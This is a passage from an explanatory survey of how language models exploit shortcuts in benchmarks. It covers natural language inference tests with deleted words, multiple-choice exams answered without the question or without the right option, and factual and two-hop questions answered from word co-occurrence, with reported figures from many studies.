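| Word overlap | 100.0% | 97.7% | 40.7% | 42.2% |
| Subsequence | 73.5% | 48.6% | 53.8% | 6.0% |
| Constituent | 80.0% | 47.2% | 34.9% | 0.8% |
| Negation | 54.3% | 53.1% | 52.4% | 54.6% |
| Position | 67.4% | 56.2% | 53.9% | 55.4% |
| Style | 70.0% | 62.5% | 52.7% | 53.8% |

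The HANS rows are not directly comparable with the first row, because HANS has two labels and MNLI has three. Llama 2 13B's scores of 6.0% and 0.8% still clearly show a problem. It scored at least 95.9% on the HANS items where "entailment" was correct, so it gave that answer almost regardless of the sentences.

GPT-4 lost 31 points on the negation test and answered "contradiction" more often, as expected if it relied on a negation shortcut. But it also lost 18 points on the position test, whose added phrases contain no negation, so some of the loss on the negation test is probably due to the strangeness of the text. The style test has the same weakness as the Shakespearean reviews, since a rewritten premise may no longer support the original label.

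Asking the models to reason step by step gave mixed results. On the constituent items, it raised GPT-4's accuracy from 80.0% to 94.0% and Llama 2 13B's from 0.8% to 41.7%. GPT-4 also improved on the position test, but its accuracy on the subsequence items fell from 73.5% to 61.3%.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts unless they reason first. The evidence is strongest when the prompt includes three worked examples from MNLI, where Llama 2's accuracy on the constituent items fell from 33.1% to 12.1% to 1.6% as the model grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. Without worked examples, though, the 70-billion version did better than the 7-billion one on all three HANS rules. GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 92.0% on the constituent items with worked examples.

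### When a small drop is the warning sign

In all the tests described so far, a competent reader could still find the right answer, so a large drop in accuracy suggested a shortcut. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) instead deleted whole classes of words, such as every noun or every verb, which left many sentence pairs making little sense. If the missing words were needed to answer, the accuracy of a model that relied on meaning would fall towards chance. A small drop is therefore the warning sign in this test, because the model must be using something other than the meaning of the full sentences.

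BERT, trained on ordinary MNLI pairs, scored 83.7% on intact test pairs and 69.8% on pairs with the nouns removed. For example, it still correctly labelled the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a" as a contradiction. But "not all are" conflicts with "every single is" whatever the missing nouns were, so BERT could have reached this answer by legitimate inference. High accuracy without nouns is strong evidence of a shortcut only for pairs whose answer depends on the nouns.

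Talman and colleagues made the same deletions in ANLI, a benchmark whose makers had tried to keep such cues out. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019, *Adversarial NLI*) built it by giving workers a premise and a label and asking for a hypothesis that would fool a model. The workers saw the model's answer and kept trying until it was wrong or they ran out of attempts. Other people then checked the label. After each of the first two rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new items and started again.

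The process weakened the cues but did not eliminate them. A RoBERTa model that saw only hypotheses scored 71.4% on SNLI, about 60% on MNLI, and 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds of ANLI. Removing nouns lowered the accuracy of a RoBERTa model that saw both sentences from 73.8% to 43.7% on the first round of ANLI. Talman and colleagues took this larger drop as a sign that ANLI is the better benchmark.

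### Retention in eight language models

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, returned to these tests in November with eight large language models. They ran four open models themselves: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3. They reached GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 through online services. All but Grok 4.7 answered without reasoning first.

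The systems begin from different levels of accuracy, which makes their drops hard to compare. The researchers therefore calculate retention, the share of above-chance performance that survives the alteration:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

s_clean is the score on intact items, s_pert is the score on altered ones, and c is chance, which is 33.3% for three labels. An R of 100 means no loss, and an R of 0 means the score fell to chance. For example, a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI scored 87.8% on intact pairs and 72.8% on pairs with the nouns removed. Those scores are 54.5 and 39.5 points above chance, so its retention, R, is 100 × 39.5 / 54.5, or about 72.

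The table gives accuracy on intact items and retention when nouns are removed. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds and come from a larger RoBERTa model.

| System | MNLI intact | MNLI retention | ANLI intact | ANLI retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
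| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Every system that answered directly kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference to the share kept. The two OLMo 3 models, which had the same training data, kept similar shares on both benchmarks, although the larger one was 10 points more accurate on intact ANLI items.

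Shuffling the words of each sentence produced a similar contrast. The four open models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 32–52% on MNLI and 2–26% on ANLI. When only nouns and verbs remained, in their original order, the same six models kept 30–38% on MNLI and 8–25% on ANLI.

The contrast does not prove that cues are responsible, because the two benchmarks also differ in content. Deleting numerals left the four open models with 96–98% of their accuracy on MNLI but only 65–71% on ANLI. Nie and colleagues found that about a third of the items they examined from ANLI's first two rounds involved numbers or quantities. Removing nouns may lower accuracy more on ANLI simply because its answers depend more on names and facts.

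### Answer bias and centred accuracy

Deleting words can also push a model towards one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 52% of intact MNLI pairs and to 87% of pairs without nouns. Its retention based on raw accuracy is only 22%, but this may understate what the model can still distinguish. For example, a model that leans heavily towards "neutral" may still give "contradiction" a higher score on real contradictions than on other pairs, even if "contradiction" never gets the highest score.

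Centred accuracy corrects for a model's lean toward one answer. For each type of alteration, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate the average score that the model gives to each answer across all items. They subtract this average from the answer's score on each item, then choose the answer with the highest result. This correction does not use the right answers. Suppose that "neutral" averages 5 and "contradiction" averages 2. On one pair, they score 5.5 and 4, so the model answers "neutral". After the subtraction, the scores are 0.5 and 2, and the answer becomes "contradiction".

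With this correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retention on MNLI is 49%. It also reduced GPT-4o's accuracy drop from 28.2 points to 20.9. The correction requires the model's scores for each answer, which were unavailable for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7. Mistral's 36%, the bottom of the MNLI range, is therefore uncorrected and may be too low. The next lowest figure among the systems that answered directly is 47%.

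Centred accuracy is better for finding out whether the altered text still contains information about the label, while raw accuracy reflects the answers the model would actually give. If a model answers "neutral" whenever a sentence stops making sense, centring removes that tendency as a bias, even though it is reasonable behaviour.

### Memorized items or surviving cues

MNLI has been public since 2017, so a language model may have seen its items in training and recognize them even without nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis derive different predictions from memorization and from shortcuts. If models recognize the items, retention should be higher for text in the training data. If they use cues in the hypothesis, retention should be higher for items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right, and removing the cue words should eliminate this advantage.

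The researchers first looked for contamination with three indicators:

- They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill it in. The model seemed to do very well at first, but it was often copying the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, it recovered 29% on MNLI and 27–34% on the ANLI rounds.
- They measured how probable each model found the least likely words in an item, since memorized text should contain fewer surprises. OLMo 3 32B found the first two rounds of ANLI the most familiar. Qwen3.8-27B showed no such pattern.
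- They searched for runs of 13 words in the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. They found the premises of 72% and 71% of items in the first two rounds of ANLI, but only 21% on MNLI. Among hypotheses of at least 13 words, they found 1–4% on both benchmarks.

The first two rounds of ANLI take their premises from Wikipedia, which explains why the text was familiar. If memorization accounted for retention, retention would have been higher on the benchmark with the more familiar text, but it was lower.

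They then compared items whose premises they had found in the training data with the other items. Four open models, four test sets and five alterations gave 80 comparisons. Only 7 showed a statistically significant difference, and these went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about 4. The search detects only exact copies, and for Qwen and Muse Glimmer it relies on another developer's training data. There were also too few matching hypotheses to learn much about memorized answers.

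The shortcut predictions held for three of the eight models. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy MNLI items (those a hypothesis-only classifier got right) than on the hard ones when nouns were removed, and 10.2 points less when the words were shuffled. The smaller OLMo and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removed words such as "not" and "never", the three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy items than on the hard ones.

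The other five models showed no consistent advantage on the easy items, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on them when nouns were missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the models they accessed through online services had memorized MNLI.

### New items that no model had seen

For a cleaner test, the researchers made 368 new items. They took premises from Wikipedia text published after September 1, 2026, and had two other language models write most of the hypotheses. Of the items, 168 followed MNLI's style, 148 avoided the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, and 52 paired sentences from different versions of the same Wikipedia article. Fourteen volunteers labeled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only items on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label.

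None of the models could have memorized these items, but the writing style still affected the results. Without nouns, all eight models kept more on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). But with only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept less on the MNLI-style items (42–59%) than on the cue-free ones (62–74%). When nouns were removed from the MNLI-style items, all eight models lost 11 to 28 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones. The difference was statistically clear for seven of them.

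This is good evidence that high retention does not require memorization. The reversal is harder to interpret, because "not" is part of a sentence's meaning as well as a cue. Among the MNLI-style contradictions, 39% contained a negation word, while none of the cue-free ones did. If a premise says the bridge is open, deleting "not" from "The bridge is not open" removes the contradiction, and a careful reader would change their answer too. The models clearly used these words, but some of that use may have been legitimate.

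The known cues also explain only part of the gap between MNLI and ANLI. With nouns removed, OLMo 3 32B kept 75% on the MNLI-style items, 57% on the cue-free items and 19% on ANLI. The cue-free items may contain less familiar cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference (2024)* reports that classifiers trained only on hypotheses written by language models did much better on hypotheses from other language models than on SNLI, so these models may share writing patterns of their own. The new items are also easier than ANLI. The eight models scored 93–98% on the intact cue-free items, so they can often draw the right inference without the known cues, even if they use them when available. Most of the new items had only one volunteer's label, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

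### Answers from background knowledge

A model can also answer correctly without the missing text if it learned the relevant facts in training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark that supplies a passage of evidence with each question. On recent test sets, a classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the most common answer, so the wording contained no obvious cue. Five language models still kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence, most likely because they had learned the medical facts in training.

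The same thing may be happening on ANLI. With the whole premise removed, the four open models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 17–39% on MNLI and 15–37% on ANLI. GPT-4o kept more on ANLI (37%) than on MNLI (26%). Weak cues in the hypotheses are one possible reason, but many ANLI hypotheses name people and things that have Wikipedia articles, so a model may be able to tell from its training whether the hypothesis is true. Deleting nouns removes those names, which would help explain why GPT-4o kept only 26% on ANLI without nouns.

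### The reasoning model

Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, did not follow this pattern. It was more accurate on intact ANLI items than on MNLI, and without nouns it kept almost as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). The other systems kept 1.6 to 4.9 times as much on MNLI as on ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise caution because the result comes from one model, tested on the first 400 items of each task and scored by raw accuracy. Mistral Large 3, the only other language model scored by raw accuracy, also had the smallest contrast between the two tasks among the systems that answered directly.

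Cues affected Grok 4.7's accuracy on the new items. With the nouns removed, it scored 50% on the MNLI-style items and 42% on the cue-free ones. Among the MNLI-style items, its accuracy fell 22.7 points less on the easy ones than on the hard ones.

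## Multiple-choice exams without the question or without the right option

Each question in a multiple-choice exam has its own options, whereas every natural language inference item has the same three possible labels. A badly written set of options can reveal which one is right. Researchers check for this by hiding part of the item, much as they did with hypothesis-only models. They show a language model the options without the question, or they remove the right option.

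The multiple-choice format dates from a 1914 reading test in Kansas and spread once machines could mark the answers. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) attributes the format's popularity in AI to simple scoring and similarity to human exams. A program scores each answer by comparing one letter with the answer key, so a single test can easily cover many subjects. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the most popular tests, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects (Pham, 2025, *Truth Behind the Scene*). Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

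The options themselves can contain several kinds of clues to the right answer. One option may look wrong because it contains a word such as "always". Another may stand out from the rest, like a single even number among odd ones. The right and wrong options may also come from different sources. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style can give the answer away.

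Here is one school science question in its ordinary form and in the two altered forms:

| Form | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Which of these is a renewable resource? (A) oil (B) coal (C) trees (D) aluminum |
| Options only | (A) oil (B) coal (C) trees (D) aluminum |
| Right option replaced | Which of these is a renewable resource? (A) oil (B) coal (C) none of the other answers (D) aluminum |

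In the second form, someone who knows about natural resources can still make a good guess. In the third, knowing that trees are renewable no longer helps. The solver has to reject oil, coal and aluminum, and may hesitate over aluminum because it is recyclable.

### Answering from the options alone

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models the answer options without the questions from MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, a collection of school science questions. The prompts contained 5 to 25 worked examples, also without questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did better than they would have by always choosing the most common correct letter. Llama 2 70B had the largest gain, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above that baseline.

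Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, extended the test to 17 open models and six benchmarks. They used base models, which have not had the later training that makes a chat assistant, because assistants may refuse to answer when there is no question. Qwen2-72B scored 48.8% on MMLU from the options alone. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag without the question and 89.2% with it. In subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options are often similar numbers or just "true" and "false", all the models scored close to chance.

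To find the cause, the researchers first shuffled the options. The average score on ARC changed only from 38.37% to 38.19%, so a preference for certain letters did not explain the results. They then kept each right option but replaced the three wrong ones with wrong options from other questions in the same subject, and Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. The right option therefore contained some clues on its own, but the model also relied on the original wrong options.

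Cao and colleagues conclude that the main cause is contamination, with models remembering which option was right in a particular set of options. To test this, they trained models on test questions from 15 subjects and compared their scores in those subjects with their scores in 15 others from the same benchmark. On CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, Llama 3 8B's options-only score rose from 33.3% to 62.9% in the subjects it had trained on, and from 32.0% to 34.4% in the others. Contamination can therefore produce high scores without the question, but the experiment does not show that it did so in the original 17 models, whose training data the researchers could not inspect. Another explanation for the replacement result is that random wrong options no longer hint at what the question was.

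The 2024 study found no sign of memorization, but its test was narrower, since it could detect only models that had memorized the letter of the right answer. Balepur and colleagues showed models the question with four identical options, all containing the right answer, or with the options left blank. The models barely beat the baseline in one case. A model that had memorized the wording of the right answer but not its letter would fail this test, and could still pick out the right answer when shown only the original options.

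### Guessing the missing question

In the same study, models also wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. They scored about as well on ARC and MMLU this way as when they answered directly from the options. The researchers examined 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 chose the right answer after writing a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of these cases, the new question meant the same as the original, although the wording was never identical.

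*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated the options-only test with 12 newer models, which could write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 model-benchmark pairs when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they did not.

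The models' written reasoning suggests how they chose. Given only the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model wrote that trees were the only renewable resource and aluminum the only metal, and that a teacher was more likely to ask about renewable resources. It picked trees. This reasoning takes knowledge of the subject as well as familiarity with exams. In a sample of ARC answers that included a guess at the missing question, the guess matched the original in 83% of the correct answers and 9% of the incorrect ones.

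Models made other choices for shallow reasons. One picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In a question about exothermic reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" because the other options (a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle) belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

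Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. In one of three checks, the researchers planted obvious cues, such as duplicate options, and the models either mentioned the cues or changed their answers. The researchers still treat the reasoning only as tentative evidence.

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it is there. Pairs of questions with the same options but different right answers can test whether it does. Balepur and colleagues give an example with the options "the sun" and "rain". One question asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks which of the two increases moisture. A model that looks only at the options would give the same answer to both and get just one right. An earlier experiment that they cite used such pairs and found that no model's high ranking was due to shortcuts in the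 options.

Newer models can also reconstruct some questions from the answer options alone. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models only the options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write the question. Another model judged whether the result matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8%, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%, and the weakest model on 9.3%. A model can produce a match by remembering the question or by inferring it from the options, so these rates don't directly measure contamination.

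In the ordinary exam, the models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on those they could not. But each model correctly answered between 55.9% and 71.0% of all the questions despite being unable to reconstruct them. Remembering or guessing the whole question is therefore unlikely to explain most of the right answers, though a model may have seen a question that it cannot reproduce.

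### Predicting answers by counting words

A question's wording can also contain cues. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, tested whether a simple classifier could find the right answers in 19 benchmarks. They trained it on part of each benchmark and tested it on the rest. Its only inputs were counts of words and word pairs, or general measures such as readability.

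These benchmarks offer the same answers for every item, such as "yes" and "no". The method does not apply directly to MMLU, where option C is a different answer in each question. To answer the question about renewable resources, a classifier would have to learn something like "options that mention trees are often right".

The researchers measured success with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for chance:

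κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a yes-or-no test with balanced answers, 60% accuracy gives a κ of 0.2 and 80% gives 0.6. The best classifier's κ exceeded 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks and 0.6 on some of them, including one about corporate lobbying and another about spatial relations.

Pacchiardi and colleagues then compared the accuracy of 44 language models on the items the classifier got right and the items it got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the first group, but the evidence fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The items in the first group may also be easier. The classifier shows that several benchmarks contain usable cues, but the comparison does not establish whether language models use them.

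### "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered these 68 questions in their original and altered forms, reasoning step by step.

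DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. For the other three models, the paper's text and its results table give different drops:

| Model | Drop according to the table | Drop according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 points | 8.8 points |
| o3-mini | 16.2 points | 16.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5 points | 33.8 points |
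| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.8 points | 36.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 36.8 points | 26.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.2 points | 38.2 points |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least either way. One question is worth about 1.5 points, so small differences between models mean little. The published confidence intervals are also doubtful, because their limits are all multiples of 1/74, which suggests they come from a set of 74 questions.

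Removing the right option changes the task, although Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should keep its score because the medical reasoning has not changed. A doctor who recognizes the right treatment can normally choose it without judging every alternative. Without that option, the doctor must decide that each remaining one is wrong, which is harder when a question asks for the "best" next step and the second-best is also reasonable. The clinician's check makes the answer key more reliable but does not make the original and altered questions equally difficult.

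No doctors took the altered test, so there is no drop in human accuracy for comparison. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tam and colleagues that, according to its title, found parallel patterns in people and language models on questions with "none of the above".

A model might also avoid "none of the other answers" whatever the question. Since that choice was right in all 68 altered questions, this habit would look the same as poor medical reasoning. Eltahir and colleagues separated the two by adding "none of these" to every question in a reading test called QuALITY, but deleting the right answer from only two of every five. Their models mostly answered without reasoning first.

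On QuALITY questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong option 10.3% of the time when the right answer was missing, and wrongly rejected all the options 18.0% of the time when it was present. This model was therefore not reluctant to answer "none". Gemma 3 12B chose a wrong option 56.3% of the time when the right answer was missing, and wrongly rejected all the options 14.6% of the time when it was present, so weaker models may still be reluctant. The model can read the passage that each QuALITY question is about, so these rates may not apply to medical exams.

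### Replacing the format with written answers

The most direct alternative is to remove the options and have the model write its own answer. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber favour this for testing knowledge, partly because people use language models more in this way. They estimate that only about 7% of requests to ChatGPT ask it to evaluate or compare answers. They also suggest having models explain their choices, since a poor explanation can show that a correct answer was a lucky guess.

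Nananukul and Kejriwal also had models write their own answers to the medical questions. The 12 models averaged 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. The two models specialized in medicine, MedGemma 4B and 27B, dropped the most, by 40.0 and 37.6 points. Another model graded the written answers, and a human expert agreed with 49 of 50 grades in a sample that also included reconstructed questions.

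Factors other than shortcuts also contribute to this drop. Recalling a diagnosis is harder than recognizing it, and a question such as "Which of the following is not a symptom?" has many right answers without the options. The models also probably received longer instructions or did more reasoning in the multiple-choice version. The recorded prompts and answers averaged about 2,200 tokens per question with the options and 700 without them, and the options themselves are far too short to account for the difference.

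*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a smaller gap when it compared the two formats on one day's news questions, using 850 pairs of answers from six models. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without, depending on the grading model. The gap ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o-mini, but the six models ranked in the same order in both formats. Multiple-choice scores can therefore overstate how much models know and still show which models know more.

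### Repairing multiple choice

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber want to keep multiple choice because scoring is objective and takes few resources, and because the format suits tasks in which a model must compare answers. They recommend that the same people or the same model write both the right and the wrong options, so that style does not reveal the right one.

They also suggest penalizing wrong answers but not blanks. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1/3 of a point. A blind guess among four options then earns 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0 on average. But a model that uses a cue to rule out two wrong options and guesses between the others still averages 1/2 − (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/3 of a point. This penalty therefore removes the expected gain from blind guessing but only reduces the gain from shortcuts.

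Another repair is to delete questions that models can answer from the options alone. Cao and colleagues shuffled each set of options four times and flagged a question if a model found the right answer at least twice. After they removed the flagged questions, accuracy on HellaSwag fell by an average of 22.8 points. This rule also removes sound questions, because a model that guesses at random gets at least two of four attempts right on about 26% of questions, and the researchers ran the test with all 17 models. On one benchmark, too few questions remained to report a result.

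Tests that delete the question also penalize models that infer it from the options. The toolkit in *BenchMarker* (2026) treats this case separately. A model answers from the options alone and then guesses the question, and a second model judges whether the guessed question requires the same knowledge as the original.

Eltahir and colleagues keep the questions but make the options harder to eliminate. Their method, answer pooling, combines questions about the same passage or topic. For example, five questions with four options each become one matching task, in which the model assigns each question a different option from a pool of 20. The chance of guessing all five correctly falls from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 1.9 million.

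On QuALITY, pooling lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy from 95.5% to 92.3% and that of Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model, from 70.4% to 46.7%. Longer prompts did not cause the drop, since all 11 models did at least as well as in ordinary multiple choice when the researchers filled the pool with right answers to questions about other passages, which were easy to reject. Eltahir and colleagues call the loss "elimination credit", the part of a score that comes from ruling out a question's own wrong options. Some of that credit may reflect partial knowledge, since ruling out an option often requires knowing why it is wrong.

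Pooling can also give a question a second acceptable answer. Screening models flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions for this reason. In the groups with no flagged question, Gemini 3.6 Flash got all five answers right 56.2% of the time, compared with 52.0% across all groups. The rate across all groups was 64.3% with ordinary multiple choice, so ambiguous questions probably explain only part of the drop.

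## Factual questions answered from words that often appear together

The names in a question can act as a cue even when the question has no answer options. A model may answer with whichever name most often co-occurs with the one in the question, meaning that both appear in the same passage of training text. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with "Google", although the right answer was Nokia. In its training text, 5,167 documents mentioned Bell Labs and Google together, and 1,744 mentioned Bell Labs and Nokia.

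This case comes from *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023). The same model, GPT-J, also gave London as the birthplace of Tim Mitchell, who was born in Detroit, and Tokyo as the place of death of Yutaka Abe, who died in Kyoto. In both cases the wrong city appeared with the name more often than the right one did. GPT-J is now old, but its training text is public, so researchers can count how often words appear together in it.

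### Counting names in the training text

Kang and Choi took their questions from LAMA, a collection of facts. Each fact has a subject (such as Bell Labs), one of 41 relations (owned by) and an answer (Nokia). They tested GPT-J and three smaller GPT-Neo models, all trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text. For each subject and possible answer, they counted the documents in the Pile that contained both, however far apart. They converted the counts into a conditional probability, which is higher when the answer appears more often with the subject.

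All four models were less accurate when this number was lower. The larger models answered more questions correctly, but they were also least accurate on facts whose names rarely appear together. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed the same pattern, although their training text is private and Kang and Choi had to use the Pile instead.

The researchers also tried answering the questions by counting alone, always choosing the candidate that appeared with the subject in the most documents. When the candidates were the right answers to other questions about the same relation, this rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. The rule doesn't use the wording of the question, but the list of candidates provides some of the same information. The list for a birthplace question, for instance, contains only places, so counting would do worse without it.

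In 38% of GPT-J's mistakes, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. The figure rose to 95% when the right answer was among those that appeared least often with the subject, but random guessing would also score high there, because almost every other candidate appears with the subject more often. The co-occurrence probabilities are better evidence. In these rarest cases, they averaged 0.01 for the right answers and 0.26 for GPT-J's wrong answers, so the model was choosing words that often appear with the subject. Co-occurrence still does not explain most of the mistakes, because in 62% of all mistakes the wrong answer did not appear with the subject more often than the right one.

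Kang and Choi fine-tuned the models on 70% of the facts and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose, but the models remained worse on rare pairings, including those they had seen in fine-tuning. The researchers then removed the 10%, 30% or 50% of training facts with the strongest pairings, so that the models trained mainly on rarer ones. Compared with removing half the facts at random, removing the half with the strongest pairings helped GPT-J memorize rare facts in the training set but made it worse on common ones. It made almost no difference on the test set, as one would expect, because learning where one person was born doesn't reveal where another was.

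### When co-occurrence is legitimate evidence

Some of this correlation reflects ordinary learning rather than shortcuts, because a model has to learn a fact from text that states it, and such text normally contains the names in both the question and the answer. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how much this exposure matters by counting the training documents that mention both names, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents contained both names, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

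Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the documents caused the right answers. They chose trivia questions, deleted every document that contained both the name in a question and the name in its answer, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model did much worse than the original on questions that had lost many documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few such documents to begin with.

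The documents Kandpal and colleagues counted often did not state the fact. When they read one document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A model could learn little more from the remaining 40% than that the two names go together. Zhang, Li and Wu report in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models fine-tuned on a few texts about a new fact tend to learn which words go together, and that models represent this differently from the fact itself.

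Co-occurrence is therefore legitimate evidence when it comes from text that states the relation in the question. It is a shortcut when the model gives the same companion whatever the relation is. One way to tell is to keep the subject and change the relation. A model that answers "Florence" when asked where Dante was born should answer "Ravenna" when asked where he died. Another is to choose facts whose right answer is not the most frequent companion, as with Bell Labs and Nokia. These facts work like an anti-test set, because following the cue gives the wrong answer. (In authorship attribution, familiarity with a famous writer can mislead a model in a similar way.)

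### Two-step questions

A direct association between two names is more of a problem when a test is supposed to measure reasoning. For example, answering "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" is supposed to require recalling that she was born in 1984 and then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, so many documents mention her and the United States together. A model could answer correctly from that association without using the year.

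A fair test therefore needs questions in which the person named (Johansson) and the final answer (the United States) never appear together in the training text. The year can appear with either of them, since the model has to learn both facts. If the model still answers correctly, it has probably combined the two facts.

Most developers keep their training text private, so outsiders can't directly check which names appeared together in it. Researchers who built such a test in 2024 instead searched large public collections of web text and excluded questions if the first name in the question and the answer might have appeared together. They also removed questions that a model could answer by guessing a common answer. Public text is a reasonable substitute because large collections tend to contain much the same facts. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents supporting each trivia question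 in five collections, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the collections (1 would mean that they ranked the questions in exactly the same order). Such a search can still miss a private document that contains both names. It also excludes some sound questions, since two names can appear in the same document without any mention of how they are related.

The 2024 test required models to answer without writing out any steps, and looked at questions for which they knew both single facts. The best models answered about 80% of the questions correctly when the intermediate fact was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year, as in the Johansson example. They did much better when they could write out the steps, because the intermediate fact was then in the text and each step became an ordinary factual question. These results are good evidence that models can combine some facts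 internally, but they also show that models often fail to combine two facts they know.

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason in several steps, suggests that shortcuts had inflated earlier results. In one experiment it describes, performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the direct associations were gone. The survey also describes evidence from knowledge editing, in which researchers change a single fact stored in a trained model. If they change Johansson's birth year to 1980, when the Olympics were in Moscow, a model that works through the year should answer "the Soviet Union". A model that still answers "the United States" may be using a direct link between Johansson and the United States. The survey traces many failed edits to parts of the network that store such links.

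Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, found that newer models are better at answering two-step questions without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of a new set of these questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered 9.7%.

### Invented people who never appear together

Researchers can rule out co-occurrence without searching the training text by inventing the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments in which models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned made-up facts through fine-tuning. The models failed to combine two made-up facts but could sometimes combine a made-up fact with a real one. For example, a model might learn that an invented woman lives in Peru and then be asked to name the capital of the country where she lives. No earlier document could have mentioned her together with Lima,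 so a right answer cannot come from the two names appearing together.

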